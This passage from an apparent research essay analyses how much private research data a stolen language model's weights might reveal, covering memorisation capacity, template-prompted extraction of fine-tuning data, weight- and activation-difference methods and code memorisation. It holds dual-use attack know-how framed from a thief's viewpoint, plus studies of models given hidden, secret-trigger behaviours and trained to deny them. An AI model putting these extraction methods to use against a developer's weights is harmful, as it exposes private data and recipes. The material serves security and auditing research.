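Here N is the number of sequences and P(x) is the probability the model gives to each one. If the model has memorised a sequence perfectly, that probability is 1, so the logarithm is zero and all 704 bits count as memorised. With no memorisation, the probability is 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, and its logarithm cancels the 704 bits exactly.

As the datasets grew, each model's total rose and then levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameter is another word for weight). Storing the parameters as 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. At 3.6 bits, a model with a trillion parameters would hold

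10¹² × 3.6 / 8 = 4.5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 450 GB

A 10 KB research note, a few pages of text, has 80,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing it would take the capacity of about 22,000 parameters.

This is a long extrapolation. The models in the capacity test had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so a trillion parameters is 50,000 times the size of the largest. Morris and colleagues also trained models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test a separate prediction about when an outsider can tell whether a text was in the training data.

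The figure also depends on the set-up. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a random-data test on another family of very small models.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a trillion parameters | Parameters for a 10 KB note |
|---|---|---|---|
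| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 GB | 22,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 250 GB | 40,000 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 100 GB | 100,000 |

Even by the lowest estimate, a million notes of 10 KB each (10 GB in total) would take up only a tenth of the space.

In practice a note should need less space than this, because a model trained on English can already predict most of the text. *LoRA Without Regret*, a fine-tuning study from Thinking Machines Lab, uses the rule of thumb that a language model can't predict about 1 bit of information per token. If the 10 KB note has 2,500 tokens, the model would need to store about 2,500 bits, which is the capacity of about 700 parameters. A note full of unusual numbers would need more.

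However, the notes must share the model's limited capacity with everything else in the training data. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and was trained on about ten trillion tokens, and calculates 3 bits of model per token. That figure counts every bit used to store the parameters. If only 3.6 bits per parameter are usable, the figure falls to 0.36 bits per token, about a third of what memorising all the training data would take.

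When Morris and colleagues trained their models on web text instead of random tokens, the models first memorised it. Once the dataset exceeded their capacity, they memorised less of each text and relied more on general patterns. A large model with more training data than it can memorise might likewise learn what research notes usually look like and recommend, but not retain a specific figure from a particular note.

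The capacity figures also come from models that trained on the same material many times, whereas a research note might appear in the training data once. Each training run processed about 2 billion sequences, so a model with a dataset of 8 million trained on each one roughly 250 times. That was too few for one model, which memorised only a little over half as much from the 8 million sequences as from smaller datasets.

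### Storage and retrieval

A model can store a fact and still be unable to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of invented people, so that they controlled everything the model could know about them. They trained a model on the biographies, taught it to answer questions about half of the people, and then asked about the other half. When each person had only one biography, the model could recite the text but answered almost none of the new questions correctly, and more fine-tuning did not help. When each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order, the model answered most of the new questions correctly.

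The usual explanation is that a model trained on a fact in only one wording associates the fact with the words before it. If a biography always gives the birthplace after the date of birth, the model may learn to produce the birthplace only after that date. If the wording and order vary, the only reliable cue is the person's name, which is also what a questioner would use. By the same reasoning, a model trained on the invented note once might complete the sentence "keep 12% of the old" but fail when asked how much web text to retain when switching to mathematics.

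Allen-Zhu and Li also found that when they added many versions of some people's biographies to the training data, the model got better at answering questions about people who had only one. It seemed to have learned a better way to store biographies in general. Similarly, if a developer's main projects are well documented, its internal research model could become better at recalling an experiment with only a thin record, which would help a thief.

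How much a model stores also depends on how often each fact appears in training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only about half that when it appeared 100 times.

Later research turned these findings into a method for teaching a model a small set of documents. Zitong Yang and colleagues at Stanford took 265 books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens, and had another model write hundreds of millions of tokens about the people and ideas in them and how those people and ideas are connected. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on this text. Its accuracy on questions about the documents, answered without access to them, rose from about 39% to 56%. Training on the original documents alone did not help. Simple paraphrases helped a little, so most of the benefit seems to have come from relating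 the facts in many ways.

A developer that wanted its research model to know its past experiments would probably do something like this, since training on the raw notes might achieve little. Making the notes useful to the developer's own staff would also make them easier for a thief to retrieve. If the notes were in the training data only by accident, as a small part of a large crawl of company files, the thief might get much less.

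Ordinary work often produces several different records of the same thing without anyone planning it. A code change at Google can appear in the training data as finished code, as a description with the matching edit, as a reviewer's comment with its fix, and as part of a timeline. The decision to keep 12% of the web text might appear in the experiment log, the configuration file, a chat about the result and the plan for the next model. The failed trials at 5% and 25% would probably get one mention each. The model may therefore be worse at recalling what the developer tried and abandoned, which is the part of a recipe that outsiders find hardest to get elsewhere.

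### The one-bit argument about reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to be a poor way to put documents into a model's weights, because it gives the model so little feedback. The model may write thousands of tokens in one attempt, or episode, and receive a single score at the end. Thinking Machines Lab argues that an episode conveys about one bit of information, while supervised training conveys an amount that grows with the number of tokens, because every token has a correct answer. By that estimate, 100,000 episodes of research tasks would convey about 100,000 bits, or 12.5 KB, only slightly more than the research note in the storage example.

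The argument applies to policy gradient methods, which change the weights after an episode by

G = S · A

Here S is the change that would make the attempt more likely, and A is the advantage, meaning how much better the attempt scored than the model's average. S depends on what the model wrote but not on the score. Whatever the update reveals about R, the rule that scores the attempts, must therefore come through A:

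I(G; R) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ B

I(G; R) is the information that the update carries about the scoring rule, H(A) is the uncertainty in the advantage, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. If an attempt can only pass or fail, B is 2 and the limit is one bit.

Usually the amount is smaller still. If the model passes with probability p, the result carries

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

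A pass-or-fail score gives a model one bit of information on average when its pass rate is 50%, but only about 0.08 bits when the rate is 1%. A model that never passes learns nothing. According to a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, each sample also takes far more computing in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out a whole attempt to get one score.

Thinking Machines Lab found experimental support for the argument using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, it could learn at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 KB, from its scores. LoRA with 3 million trainable parameters did as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement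 learning on 5.3 million episodes, could have learned up to about 660 KB from its scores.

But the limit covers only information about the scoring rule. S also contains a lot of information about the episode's text, including the prompt, because the change that makes an attempt more likely depends on what the model had just read. Suppose the model reads the invented note during a task, writes 12% into a configuration file and gets a good score. The update makes that answer more likely next time, and after enough similar episodes the model might write 12% without seeing the note. Researchers have found reinforcement-learning prompts in models' output, which would be surprising if 100,000 episodes could leave behind only 12.5 KB of information in total.

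The argument also depends on how the developer trains the model. Thinking Machines Lab points out that some other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract much more from each episode, for example by teaching the model to predict what it will observe. Scoring every step also gives more feedback than scoring only the result. If the developer fine-tunes the model on only the successful attempts, the model is trained to predict every token in them, and the one-bit limit no longer applies.

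A few bits can still record a valuable research result. Recording which of 16 candidate percentages is best takes only four bits, but finding out might take 16 training runs. 12.5 KB could hold 25,000 such choices, though training would never store them that efficiently. Reinforcement learning on real research tasks could therefore make a model much better at judging which settings to try, while leaving it with almost no record of the experiments that taught it.

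## Can the training data be recovered from the weights?

A thief can run a stolen model as often as they like, so the easiest way to look for training data is to have the model generate text freely and check whether any of it was in the data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that this works much better when the model is given the right opening text.

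### Starting from the chat template

A chatbot receives every conversation in a fixed format called a chat template, in which special tokens mark where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Developers introduce these tokens only in post-training, so the model associates them with post-training data. When Barbero and colleagues gave models only the token that opens a user's turn, the models wrote a question and then answered it. Other researchers had already used this method to produce cheap synthetic training data, and had guessed that some of it repeated the model's real training data.

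Checking that guess requires a model whose training data are public. Barbero and colleagues chose OLMo 2, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 family, which has a public fine-tuning set of about 939,000 examples. They generated a million samples with the version that has 13 billion weights and looked for the closest training example to each one. To measure closeness they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If every vector has length 1, the similarity of texts a and b is

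sim(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

and identical texts score 1. They counted a sample as memorised if it scored at least 0.95, a threshold they picked by reading samples at various scores.

The more usual measure counts the single-character edits d(A, B) needed to turn one text into the other:

1 − d(A, B) / (length of the longer text)

At the common threshold of 0.9 on this measure, almost none of 100,000 samples counted as memorised. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching understates how much data the method extracts at least tenfold.

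One of their examples shows why. The model wrote a multiple-choice question asking for y in 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y. A training example asks the same question, with the same answer and nearly the same working, but the model had changed all four wrong options and some of the wording. The two texts had an embedding similarity of 0.986 but a string similarity of only 0.699.

The two versions are about equally useful to someone who wants maths problems to train on. Changed numbers matter more in a research recipe. An embedding model would probably give very similar vectors to the invented note about keeping 12% of the old web text and to a version that said 15%. The higher count therefore shows that many more training examples can be recovered in substance than word for word, but the numbers that come back wrong may be the ones a thief wants.

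The model reproduced some training examples much more readily than others. It was most likely to reproduce those with similar text in pretraining or midtraining, and those that appeared in several versions. Starting from the template's user marker also improved recovery. With 1,000 samples for each starting point, the average best match scored 0.892 with the marker and 0.857 with only the token that separates documents.

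### Training a new model on the extracted data

*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two goals a data thief might have: reconstructing the original text, and retraining, where the thief wants data good enough to train another model to similar ability, whether or not it matches the original. To test retraining, Barbero and colleagues collected about 930,000 extracted samples, cleaned them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight base version of OLMo 2. They compared the result with the same base model fine-tuned on the real data.

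| Benchmark | Real data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Less well-known facts (PopQA) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness (TQA) | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Instruction following (IFE) | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

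The extracted data did about as well as the original on most of these, although it had only 850 million tokens compared with 1.3 billion. The score on instruction following fell sharply, and Barbero and colleagues suspect the model had produced too few examples of that kind. The score on competition maths also fell.

This is a good result for retraining but weak evidence that the training data was reconstructed. Training one model on another's output (distillation) often passes on ability even when the output is new text. Some of the extracted samples were close copies of training data and some were not, and the benchmark scores don't show how much each contributed. A thief who has the weights also has less need to retrain, because they already have the model the original data produced. The extracted data would be more useful for moving the stolen model's abilities into a different model.

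### Questions from reinforcement learning

Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning from a base model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They prompted it with the opening of its own template and generated 100,000 samples. The model consistently wrote a question, then reasoning, then an answer, and some of the questions matched training questions word for word. One of these was to find the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2) / (2 + 3z).

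This surprised the researchers because fine-tuning on worked examples directly makes particular text more likely, while reinforcement learning rewards the model for its answers, not for learning the questions. Even so, reinforcement learning made many of the 142,770 training questions more likely than they were under the base model, raising the probability of some from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

They offer a possible explanation, which they call speculation. Suppose an update makes the answer A more likely after the question Q. To a first approximation, its effect on the question itself is

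log P(Q) after ≈ log P(Q) before + η · (∇log P(A|Q) · ∇log P(Q))

Each ∇ term is the direction of weight change that makes that text more likely, and the dot between them is a dot product. If the two directions partly agree, the product is positive, and training on the answer also makes the question more likely. A question about dividing polynomials and its solution share symbols and vocabulary, so some agreement seems natural. This fits the earlier point that the one-bit limit does not cover what an update reveals about the prompt.

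Barbero and colleagues also ran a retraining test. They trained a Qwen 2.5 base model by reinforcement learning on 57,000 real questions, extracted 100,000 samples from the trained model, filtered them, and trained the same base model again on 57,000 of those. The second model did about as well as the first on four sets of maths problems.

People who use a closed chatbot can't normally start it this way, because the company's servers wrap the template around whatever they type. Someone with the weights controls every token of the input and can find the special tokens in the vocabulary. If a developer had trained its research model by reinforcement learning on real research tasks, prompting with the template might recover the task descriptions, including any notes and logs pasted into them. It would help less with plain documents used in continued pretraining, which usually have no template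 around them. A thief also couldn't look up each sample in the real training set, as Barbero and colleagues could.

### Subtracting the base model

Several other methods need the base model's weights as well as the fine-tuned model's. By the update rule in the first section, the difference between them, w_final − w_base, is the sum of the updates made during fine-tuning, which depends on the fine-tuning data.

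*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* describes a way to use this difference, called SELECT, which looks for existing text that would have pushed the base model in the same direction. For each candidate text x it computes the update u(x) that training on x would cause, and scores the text by

u(x) · (w_final − w_base)

A text scores high if its update points from the base model towards the final one. SELECT builds up a set one text at a time so that the sum of all the updates points in that direction. Just taking the top-scoring texts works badly, because they tend to resemble each other. SELECT also computes updates at several points on a straight line between the two models, in place of the missing checkpoints. To save computing, it uses only the gradient of the last layer.

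The main test used a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 news items to sort news into four topics. The researchers used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, then trained a new classifier on those passages using topic labels from the fine-tuned model. They repeated this for sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes and for judging whether film reviews were positive.

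| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia classes (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the true data for news, but less than half the gap on the other two tasks. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights fine-tuned on web documents, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 3.31 with random selection, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the true data. Exact knowledge of the optimizer did not matter very much, since SELECT still beat random selection when the new model used a different one.

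But SELECT finds substitutes for the training data, and these need not look much like the original. The researchers measured how far the selected texts were in meaning from the true news data. The distance was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for SELECT, and fell to 0.685 only when they replaced all the selected texts with true examples. A Wikipedia passage about a football club can help teach a model to recognise sports news without revealing any of the original news items.

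This limits what the method can do with private documents. If the candidates are public web pages, SELECT might find public papers on data mixing, which would suggest that the research model had learned about the subject. It couldn't find the note about the 12%, because the note isn't among the candidates. The results improved as the researchers put more of the true data into the candidate pool, so a thief who had also stolen documents might use the method to pick out those used in training, but would already have the documents. The thief could also have the stolen model write the candidates, as Barbero and colleagues did, and then score them with SELECT. That seems worth trying, but the scores would have to distinguish between notes that differ by one number.

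### Estimating the data mixture

A mixture is a more modest target than a document. *WARP* uses similar arithmetic to estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known categories. It creates 15 intermediate models by blending the weights of the base and final models:

w_α = (1 − α)·w_base + α·w_final

At each one, it takes sample texts from every category and measures how strongly training on them would push the model towards the final weights. A category that made up much of the fine-tuning data should usually push harder. The simpler version of WARP converts the average pushes directly into percentages. The more accurate version uses a small network for this, trained on other fine-tuned models whose data mixtures are known.

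In tests on four datasets, the more accurate version of WARP had an average error of 0.046 for BERT, an older Google language model, and 0.104 for the smallest GPT-2. Guessing that all categories had equal shares gave an error of 0.154. A simpler method checks which sample texts the fine-tuned model predicts better than its base model does. Its error on BERT was 0.063, so most of the improvement there doesn't depend on comparing weights. WARP needed no real intermediate checkpoints and did better with its blended models than with real ones, perhaps because real training takes a noisier path.

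WARP estimates quantities such as the percentage of old web text in a mix, but an error of 0.104, or about ten percentage points, is too large to reliably tell 12% from 5%, the share that made the model worse at ordinary prose according to the invented note. Even BERT's error of nearly five points would leave a thief unsure whether to use 8% or 16%.

WARP also had information that a thief would lack. It was given the categories and could draw labelled samples from the same source as the training data, and its trained network learned from 32 models with known mixtures. The categories were classes within a single dataset, such as news topics, and each model had trained on only 5,000 examples. WARP's developers say it remains open whether the method would work on large models that go through several kinds of training, where a straight line between two sets of weights may poorly approximate the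 path that training took between them.

### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

A thief may want to know what a model learned before trying to recover the text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can be quite easy when all the fine-tuning data are about one thing. They compared activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, and not the weights themselves. They ran a fine-tuned model and its base on the same 10,000 random web texts, took the activations halfway through each network for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position:

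δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base)

δ contained information about the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes, the researchers translated δ into tokens and got words like "culinary". When they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it wrote, the model included recipes in its answers to unrelated questions.

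The researchers tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Some had been trained on false facts or bad advice, and others to keep a word secret in a guessing game or to express a preference for cats. An AI agent saw the translated tokens and altered answers, could ask five questions, and then had to say what the fine-tuning was about. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. The best agent without the tokens and altered answers did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The better-informed agent earned a high score for detail on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

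The trace survived when Minder and colleagues replaced the immediate base model with an older version from before chat training. A thief with an earlier version of the model might therefore not need the checkpoint saved just before training on the research data.

The strength of the trace depends on how narrow the data are. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by always leaning towards cakes. They mixed ordinary web text into the data for models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten about the false facts weakened the trace a good deal, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. In some cases the model also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain why the trace weakened. Fine-tuning for general chat left little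 or no trace, and fine-tuning for a broader specialist field left a partial one.

### Subtracting the base model's predictions

Knowing that a model has learned about data mixing would be of little use to a thief who had stolen it for that reason. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered more of the detail by comparing the two models' predictions. At each step of writing, they scored possible next tokens by

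(1 + β)·log P_fine-tuned − β·log P_base

with β set to 1, and considered only tokens that the fine-tuned model itself found reasonably likely. Suppose both models are completing the invented note. The fine-tuned model gives "12" and "15" a probability of 0.2 each, and the base model gives "12" only 0.05 but "15" 0.2. With β at 1, each token's weight is its fine-tuned probability squared, divided by its base probability. This comes to 0.8 for "12" and 0.2 for "15", so the method is four times as likely to write "12". It favours whatever fine-tuning made more likely, even if the fine-tuned model alone would not have preferred it.

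Brzozowski and colleagues left out the chat template and began with an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In". They tested 20 of the models Minder and colleagues had studied, all of which had learned false facts. For 16 of the 20, the output averaged at least 4 out of 5, where a score of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the training data. The activation method averaged 2.42 on the same scale. The subtraction mattered most for the largest model, which had 32 billion weights. Without it, that model averaged 1.82, because its output drew mostly on general knowledge instead of what it had just learned. With subtraction and better settings, it averaged 4.36.

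The cake-baking facts were the hardest to recover, since they required exact temperatures and proportions. On the largest model, both methods scored only 1 or 2 on these facts at the default settings. This suggests that learning rates and data percentages may also be hard to recover, since they too are mostly numbers in unremarkable sentences.

The method also recovered a name that nobody had meant to teach the models. The Claude model that wrote the training documents kept using the same invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, as a baking researcher in one set and a political analyst in another. In four of the five sets, she appeared in between a quarter and just over half of the documents, and her name came up repeatedly in every model's output. Names of people, projects and tools that recur in a lab's records might be recovered in the same way, well before a number that appeared only once.

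Li and colleagues' method also compares a fine-tuned model's predictions with a base model's, but it starts from part of a training example. The attacker knows some of the question and wants the answer, or the reverse. On average, the method improved reconstruction by about 10% over asking the fine-tuned model alone. The attacker did not need the exact base model, although having it helped. A spy who had seen half of a research plan could use a stolen model this way to guess the rest.

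### Having the model describe what it learned

A model can also learn to report on its own fine-tuning. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on most of these versions so that each version would name its own topic when the adapter was attached. On 100 versions left out of this training, the adapter averaged 4.76 out of 5 with one Qwen model, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly. A second adapter could summarise the news stories a model had trained on.

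Neither adapter was useful for the other's task. Goel and colleagues trained a third to report the secret codes, but it got none of 100 right on any of the five models they tried, which is about what guessing three random digits would achieve. They suggest that recovering a code may be harder in principle, because the model learned to recognise the code and never had to write it.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such an adapter for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using a much wider range of learned behaviours. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to admit them. An investigating agent with the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours, compared with 53% with the next best tool. In a separate comparison of Qwen models, the success rate rose from 38% at 0.6 billion weights to 77% at 14 billion.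 But the adapter often reported behaviours the model didn't have, usually ones from its own training examples.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice by using 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety. The paper's adapters learned to report whether fine-tuning had made a model more or less willing to help with various kinds of harmful request. They generally did better when given the changes made by fine-tuning as a separate input.

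These adapters report topics and habits, which is much less than reproducing an experiment log. But one experiment by Shenoy and colleagues is relevant to a thief who has only a single set of weights. They took a model that already had a hidden behaviour, fine-tuned copies of it to add other behaviours, and trained an adapter to report only the additions. The adapter still reported the original behaviour 8% to 10% of the time, although direct questioning of the model had never revealed it. A thief could in principle fine-tune copies of a stolen research model on made-up research notes, train an adapter to report those notes, and then use it to ask about the real notes in the original training data. False reports would be a serious problem, since the thief would have no list of the real notes to check them against.

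### Large models trained on mixed private data

The studies that recovered specific text or facts used models with at most 32 billion weights, and the methods that work directly on the weights were tested on much smaller models. It is unclear whether recovery is easier or harder with larger models. They can store more and seem better at describing what they have learned, but new material is harder to pick out because they already contain more information.

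The mix of data is probably the greater difficulty. Suppose a developer had a million research notes of 2,500 tokens each and included them once in a trillion tokens of company material, about the size of Google's internal training set. The notes would be

(10⁶ × 2,500) / 10¹² = 0.25%

of the total. The activation method had already failed when the false facts made up half of the samples. When Google's engineers mixed some of the original pretraining data back in, they were trying to protect the model's general ability, but this should also weaken the traces that these methods look for.

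A thief looking for a training recipe has one advantage over the researchers who ran these tests, which is knowing what subject to look for. Minder, Brzozowski and their colleagues started from random text or near-empty prompts because they wanted to find out what a model had learned without knowing the subject. A thief could start with a sentence about data mixes or learning rates, then compare the stolen model's predictions with the base model's from there. This should help with material that is rare in the data as a whole but common on that subject, though no one tried this in the tests with mixed data.

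Whether the thief can get a base model depends on when the developer added the research notes to the training data. If the notes were in the pretraining data from the beginning, there may be no version of the model trained without them. If the developer added them later, the earlier checkpoint probably still exists, since the developer would need it to try again with different data. Methods that subtract weights or activations need two versions of the same network, so a public model from another developer won't work for them, though it might work for comparing predictions.

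A thief would have the best chance of recovering training data from a research model made by briefly fine-tuning a finished general model on research records alone, with both models stored on the same servers. Brzozowski and colleagues recovered names and numbers under similar conditions. A developer could make recovery harder by mixing in other data and storing the general model elsewhere, but a thief could still prompt the research model with its chat template.

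## Would the model reproduce private code and internal conventions?

Much of a training recipe exists as code, because the program that runs the training has to get its settings from somewhere. Suppose a developer keeps the settings from the invented note about old web text in a file like this:

```
class MidtrainDefaults:
    old_web_share = 0.12     # share of old web text in the mix
    lr_restart = 0.33        # learning rate, as a fraction of peak
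    judge_mix_after = 40e9   # tokens to train before comparing mixes
```

Any competent programmer could write the layout. The secret is the three numbers.

A stolen model trained on this file might complete it word for word after seeing the first line. It might also write new code that does the same job, such as a function with different names that still sets aside 12% of the mix for old web text. A search for copied text would miss that, but the thief would have the number. Or the model might have learned only the developer's conventions, such as its names, libraries, file layout and usual way of doing things. It would then write `build_mix(MidtrainDefaults())` in the right style but give no numbers. The thief could still learn that the developer treats old web text as a separate ingredient, and might infer from the name `judge_mix_after` that early comparisons mislead.

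Programmers set defaults so that nobody has to type the values again. The names in this file might appear in hundreds of other files, but the numbers only in this one. However, many training programs save a full list of settings with each run, and if the developer trained the model on those records, 0.12 could appear hundreds of times in the training data too.

### Exact copies

Whether a model reproduces code depends a great deal on how many copies of it were in the training data. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned the StarCoder2 family of open code models on 20,000 Java files that StarCoder2's developers had left out of the original training data. They gave each model 100 tokens from one of the files and checked whether it wrote the next 50 exactly. They also ran this test on the models before fine-tuning, because some code is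 easy to guess.

| Copies of the passage in the fine-tuning data | 3 billion weights, before | After | 15 billion weights, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

Training went over the data three times, so even a passage with one copy appeared three times during training. More context also helped. Given 250 tokens of context, the larger model completed 88.8% of the most repeated passages.

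Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to leak fine-tuning data, but their figures show this only for passages with more than three copies. For rarer passages, which matter most for a research recipe, fine-tuning raised the larger model's score more.

A model has to get 50 tokens in a row right to pass this test, which seems much harder than recalling one number. At a success rate of 7.5%, the chance of getting each token right averages about

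0.075^(1/50) ≈ 0.95

But most tokens in a Java file can be predicted from Java's grammar or from names a few lines up. The model probably makes most of its mistakes on tokens that can't be predicted from the rest of the file, such as 0.12, so this average is weak evidence of how well it recalls default values.

How much a model reproduces also depends on the kind of text. Salerno and colleagues sorted one set of repeated passages by hand and found that the larger model reproduced 69% of licence notices, 55% of dictionaries and other "data carriers", and 39% of ordinary program logic. A configuration file most resembles a data carrier. Data carriers also survived further training better than licences. In a sample from the larger model's original training data, fine-tuning reduced the share it could reproduce from 81% to 29% for data carriers and from 76% to 12% for licences. If a developer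 trains a model on its code and then puts it through several more stages, a thief would recover more of the code from a checkpoint saved just after the code training.

Commercial code models can also output short values. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) cites an earlier test in which GitHub Copilot wrote 2,702 hard-coded credentials and Amazon's CodeWhisperer wrote 129 keys. Someone who gets a password this way can quickly test whether it works, but there is no such test for a number like 0.12.

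All these rates apply only when the person asking already has the beginning of the file. A thief with only the weights would have to get that beginning from the model. If the model can reproduce the developer's conventions for starting files, the thief can have it write many openings and continue from each. A thief who also took some of the code used to run the model would have real openings to work from.

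### Code that works the same way

Exact matching gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised, as *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) points out. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for some of the rest by running the code. They gave Olmo 3 models the name and arguments of a function from the midtraining data, along with up to 250 tokens of the code before it. An AI coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs and computed

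similarity = inputs on which both behave identically / inputs tried

They counted a function as memorised in this sense if the similarity was at least 0.8, the wording was clearly different, and a checkpoint from before midtraining failed the same test. This test is quite strict about numbers. If a function returns the shares of a data mix and the model writes 15% where the original has 12%, every output is wrong and the similarity is zero.

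Depending on the programming language and dataset, between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions met this standard for the 32-billion-weight model, and between 0.7% and 2.8% for the 7-billion-weight model. Near-verbatim copying, measured with the same kind of before-and-after comparison, ranged from 0.3% to 1.0% across all the models tested. The two kinds of test mostly flagged different functions. For the larger model, comparing text missed 92% of the functions that running the code caught.

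One of their examples resembles the configuration file. A function in the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. The larger model rebuilt it with a completely different structure and matched the original's output on 80% of inputs, so it had kept the values, though not the wording. The earlier checkpoint wrote unrelated code that matched on none.

Repetition of an idea mattered here too, even when the wording differed. Python functions that the model reproduced in behaviour but not in text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data that did similar things but were written differently, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Developers usually remove copied text before training, but this would leave most of these near-duplicates in place. A research group that has written the same data-mixing step for six projects may therefore have taught it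 to the model quite well without ever copying a file.

It is uncertain how far these rates apply to training code. Meeus and colleagues wanted functions whose owners would not want them leaked, so they had another model select functions containing details such as pricing rules or operating thresholds, and reject standard machine-learning code such as data loading and training loops. It is unclear whether a file of unusual training settings would have passed this filter. The midtrained models had also become better at programming in general, so some of the apparent memorisation may be better guessing.

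Rates can be much higher when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small private collection. In *VeriLeaky*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on public examples of Verilog, a language for describing chips, and on 703 modules from their own research projects. They then prompted it with the training instructions, which gave each module's name, inputs and outputs, and a short description. Across 27 combinations of settings, the generated designs were functionally equivalent to the originals at an average of 32% of the points that a checking program compared, with a maximum of 46.5%. By a separate measure of structural similarity, up to 38% of designs counted as leaks.

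This test was deliberately a worst case, and part of the model's success came from ordinary skill. When Wang and colleagues used new descriptions written by GPT-4o, the best model got a design at least 80% right on the first attempt 15.6% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a model trained with the same settings but without the private modules. Many of the modules follow well-known designs, which a thief would already have.

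They also tried a defence that replaced constants and other parts of the private code with versions that depend on a secret key. This reduced functional equivalence by a little under ten percentage points on average, but the model then wrote noticeably worse code. An AI developer could more simply keep its default values in files that it leaves out of training. This would hardly affect a coding assistant, which can write `MidtrainDefaults()` without knowing what is inside, but it would matter more for a model meant to plan experiments.

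### What company models have learned

Companies have been training code models on internal material for several years. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila et al., 2023) describes CodeCompose, a completion tool that Meta built on the public model InCoder. When the paper was written, 16,000 Meta developers had used the tool, and 8% of their code came directly from it. These figures show that the tool was useful, but not how much Meta's code contributed. Meta later moved to a version of CodeLlama that it had fine-tuned on its own data (*Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring*, 2024).

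*ChipNeMo* (2023) reports that Nvidia made Llama 2 models better at chip-design tasks, with no loss of general ability, by further pretraining them on chip-design material. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, beat GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design software, and roughly matched it at summarising bugs. According to *ChipAlign* (2024), Nvidia used 24 billion tokens of documents and code for the pretraining, then about 57,000 examples for fine-tuning. Nvidia also adapted a search system for the model, so some of its answers may have drawn on documents in the prompt.

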